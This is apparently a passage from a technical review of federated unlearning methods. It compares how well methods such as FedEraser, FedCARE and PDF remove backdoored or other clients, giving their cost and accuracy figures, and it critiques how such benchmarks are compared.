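| Method | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | Recovery rounds | Storage (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedUP-pruning | 56 to 56 | 3 | 2.7 |
| NoT | 56 to 50 | 20 | 0.2 |
| FedEraser | 56 to 56 | 20 | 54 |

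The storage figures are consistent with a model size of about 0.25 MB. NoT needs only the global model. FedUP-pruning needs 11 sets of weights, one from the global model and ten from clients in a single round. FedEraser needs 20 times as much storage as FedUP-pruning, as expected if the server kept 11 sets for each of 20 rounds.

NoT used the least storage. Both NoT and FedEraser ran for 20 rounds, but FedEraser had regained its accuracy by then, while NoT was still six points short. Recovery with NoT would therefore take more than 20 rounds, if it happened at all.

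They also compared FedUP-pruning with NoT after a backdoor attack on ResNet-18, again with CIFAR-10. Both methods removed the backdoor.

| Clients (malicious) | IID rounds, FedUP-pruning and NoT | Non-IID rounds, FedUP-pruning and NoT | Final non-IID accuracy, FedUP-pruning and NoT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (2) | 2 and 10 | 2 and 20 | 73 and 71 |
| 10 (3) | 2 and 5 | 2 and 20 | 74 and 73 |
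| 10 (4) | 1 and 6 | 1 and 20 | 73 and 72 |
| 20 (8) | 2 and 15 | 2 and 20 | 73 and 72 |
| 20 (9) | 3 and 10 | 2 and 12 | 71 and 71 |

With ten clients, four attackers and non-IID data, retraining took 23 rounds, only three more than NoT. Romandini and colleagues had to write their own version of NoT because its code was not public, and they used the best pruning rate for FedUP-pruning in each setting. Both could have widened the gap, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between 2 rounds and 20.

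### Time and operations

Li and colleagues measured running time and floating-point operations in their tests of FedCARE. The table covers removing one backdoored client out of ten, using ResNet-18 and strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Operations by remaining clients (quadrillions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 7,892 | 5.66 |
| NoT | 4,023 | 2.77 |
| MoDe | 3,438 | 1.72 |
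| FedEraser | 1,429 | 2.17 |
| FedSE | 1,381 | 3.43 |
| FedOSD | 479 | 0.87 |
| FedCARE | 200 | 0.19 |

MoDe needed a fifth fewer operations than FedEraser but took 2.4 times as long. FedSE needed more operations than any other method except retraining, yet only FedOSD and FedCARE were faster. Operation counts leave out communication and work on the server, and they add up the work of all clients even when clients train at the same time. Another drawback of NoT and MoDe is that they did not fully remove the backdoor.

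FedCARE's advantage over retraining depends on what it has to remove. All four tests below used non-IID data and the same dataset, network and number of clients.

| Removal task | Retraining time (seconds) | FedCARE time (seconds) | Reduction in time | Reduction in operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One client with a backdoor | 7,892 | 200 | 39 times | 30 times |
| One client without a backdoor | 7,892 | 125 | 63 times | 38 times |
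| A tenth of one client's data | 8,696 | 138 | 63 times | 38 times |
| One class, from all clients | 8,587 | 301 | 29 times | 10 times |

Li and colleagues highlight the 63-fold speed-up, but the relevant figure for an operator with a backdoor is 39.

The operation counts also favour FedCARE because they cover only the remaining clients. They leave out the gradient ascent, which the removed client does, and the training of the image generator, which the server does. Retraining is counted in full because the remaining clients do all of it. Li and colleagues report the generator's computation separately, arguing that the server trains it once and can reuse it for later removals.

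### Choosing which clients take part in recovery

Most methods use all the remaining clients for recovery. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, propose using only some of them. Their method, PDF, keeps a short record of each client during training and uses it to choose the most useful clients when a removal request arrives.

The record covers only the model's last layer. It contains the average direction of the client's updates and a number sᵢ that measures how closely they agreed with the global model's changes. A round counts 1.7 times as much if the estimated fall in the loss is at least 1% greater than in the previous round. The reasoning is that updates sent while the model is learning quickly have a more lasting effect.

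When the server has to remove a client, it calculates how similar each remaining client's average direction is to the removed client's. Call this cᵢ. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the client's score is

pᵢ = β sᵢ + (1 − β)(1 − cᵢ)

where β sets the balance between preserving accuracy and forgetting. Suppose β is 0.5. A client with sᵢ = 0.8 and cᵢ = 0.3 scores 0.75. A client with sᵢ = 0.9 and cᵢ = 0.8 scores only 0.55, because its updates resemble the removed client's and might teach the model the same things again. The server then runs 20 rounds with the highest-scoring clients.

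Recording each client's updates to the model's last layer takes little storage. With ten classes, ResNet-18's last layer has 5,130 parameters, so records for 64 clients take about 1.3 MB. However, the server has to see each client's update to that layer, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

Nguyen and Pham trained with 64 clients and removed one that had mislabelled its data. They used 25 of the remaining 63 for recovery. To test the scoring rule, they also chose the 25 clients in other ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on the remaining clients' CIFAR-10 data.

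| Clients used | Strongly non-IID | Mildly non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 with the highest scores | 54.5 | 82.8 |
| 25 with the highest scores, all rounds counted equally | 49.6 | 81.5 |
| 25 with the lowest scores | 41.1 | 81.9 |
| 25 most similar to the removed client | 37.7 | 81.7 |
| All 63, full retraining | 55.3 | 86.9 |

The choice of clients mattered a lot when their data differed greatly and hardly at all otherwise. The test did not include a comparison with 25 randomly chosen clients, so it is unclear how much better using the scores is than using whichever clients are available.

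On strongly non-IID Fashion-MNIST data, accuracy rose from 79.3% with 10 clients to 86.0% with 25, but only to 86.4% with 35.

The experiments did not include a backdoor. Choosing clients unlike the attacker might happen to exclude undetected accomplices. But an accomplice that trains mostly on ordinary images could closely match the global model and get a high score.

Nguyen and Pham report that PDF reduces communication on CIFAR-10 by about 69%, from 845 GB for retraining to 259 GB. The 259 GB includes 215 GB for the original training, so the removal itself used 45 GB. The 845 GB is consistent with all 63 clients taking part in every round of retraining, although only 16 took part in each round of the original training. Retraining with 16 clients per round would use about 215 GB. Compared with such retraining, PDF uses 79% less communication if only the removal counts, or 40% less if both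 totals include the original training.

### Why speed-ups from different papers cannot be ranked

FedEraser shows how much a speed-up depends on the experiment. Here are four comparisons with retraining, the first by the method's developers.

| Comparison | Setup | Retraining time divided by FedEraser time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20 clients | 4.0 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, backdoor | 5.5 |
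| Zhao and colleagues | MNIST, 20 clients, backdoor | 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated wireless network, 21 clients | About 1.1 |

In a wireless simulation by Zhao and colleagues, FedEraser saved only 9% to 11%, even with the best division of bandwidth and processing power they could find. FedEraser did not skip any rounds in this simulation, and clients had to train to the same local accuracy in both cases, whereas the original method saves time by having them train less.

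Stopping rules also differ, and low overhead is of no use if a method stops before the model works. Romandini and colleagues counted the rounds until accuracy recovered, while Nguyen and Pham gave PDF a fixed 20 rounds. In Nguyen and Pham's strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 test, FedEraser added 21 GB of communication, less than half as much as PDF. But its accuracy on the remaining clients' data was 9.7%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. In Li and colleagues' test on the same dataset, FedEraser came close to the retrained model's accuracy.

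Nguyen and colleagues, who developed FOUL, propose a measure called time-to-forget, which is the average drop per round in accuracy on the removed clients' data. FOUL scored more than 0.32, compared with 0.13 for retraining. But a method can get a high score by ruining the model, just as it can get a low attack success rate that way.

Counting operations per round and counting them over a whole run can give opposite rankings. FOUL needed the fewest operations per round of the ten methods in its own paper, and FedRecovery, which removes a client's stored contributions on the server and then adds noise, needed the most. In Nguyen and Pham's CIFAR-10 totals, which include the original training, FOUL needed the most operations of any removal method, and FedRecovery was among those that needed the fewest. FOUL makes clients do extra work during training to prepare for a removal that may never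 happen, while FedRecovery needs no further training from the clients.

Absolute operation counts are also hard to compare across papers. One round of retraining in the FOUL paper took 58 quadrillion operations, more than the 47 quadrillion that Nguyen and Pham report for an entire retraining run. Both papers used ResNet-18, but the FOUL experiments probably used much larger images.

A fair comparison would start every method from the same backdoored model and stop each one when its attack success rate and clean accuracy came within a fixed distance of those of the retrained reference model. Retraining would use the same number of clients per round as the original training.

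### How large the tests have been

Most of the removal tests described so far used between 5 and 100 simulated clients. The tests of FedRecover, UnlearnGuard and SCRUB-FL were at the top of that range, and Nguyen and Pham used 64. Li and colleagues used ten. *Split Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also used ten, in systems where each client runs the first layers of the network and the server runs the rest.

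These numbers are realistic for a group of hospitals but not for phones. Simulations also make it easy to keep every client available. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their FOUL experiments on a single graphics processor, where no client loses its connection or runs out of battery.

The networks were small too. UnlearnGuard's 100 clients trained a network with about 250,000 weights. ResNet-18 is the usual choice for harder image tasks, and the FOUL experiments used networks as large as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. DistilBERT, which Wu and colleagues repaired by subtraction and distillation, has about 66 million.

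Researchers have begun to test removal on much larger language models, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so clients need to send only those matrices. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that LoRA suits unlearning because the knowledge to remove is usually only a small part of a model's knowledge.

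LoRA also reduces the storage needed. At 2 bytes per weight, one full update to a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB, so a history of 100 clients over 2,000 rounds would take 3,200 TB. If LoRA's added matrices had 20 million weights, the same history would take 8 TB, and storing only a running sum of each client's updates would take 4 GB in total.

*Oblivionis* (2025) removes part of one client's data from the LoRA matrices, and then the clients resume fine-tuning. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) removes a whole client, with the work done on the server. It first takes out that client's largest contributions to the LoRA matrices, then trains a separate network to reproduce the change.

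*FIRM* (2026) needs only one round. Some clients send updates for forgetting, others send information about what the model should keep, and the server combines them without seeing any data. Its experiments covered models with up to 8 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as DistilBERT. But they tested whether the models forgot chosen knowledge, such as hazardous information or the contents of books, and not whether a trigger was disabled. How well FIRM works with poisoned updates or when clients drop out is still an open question.
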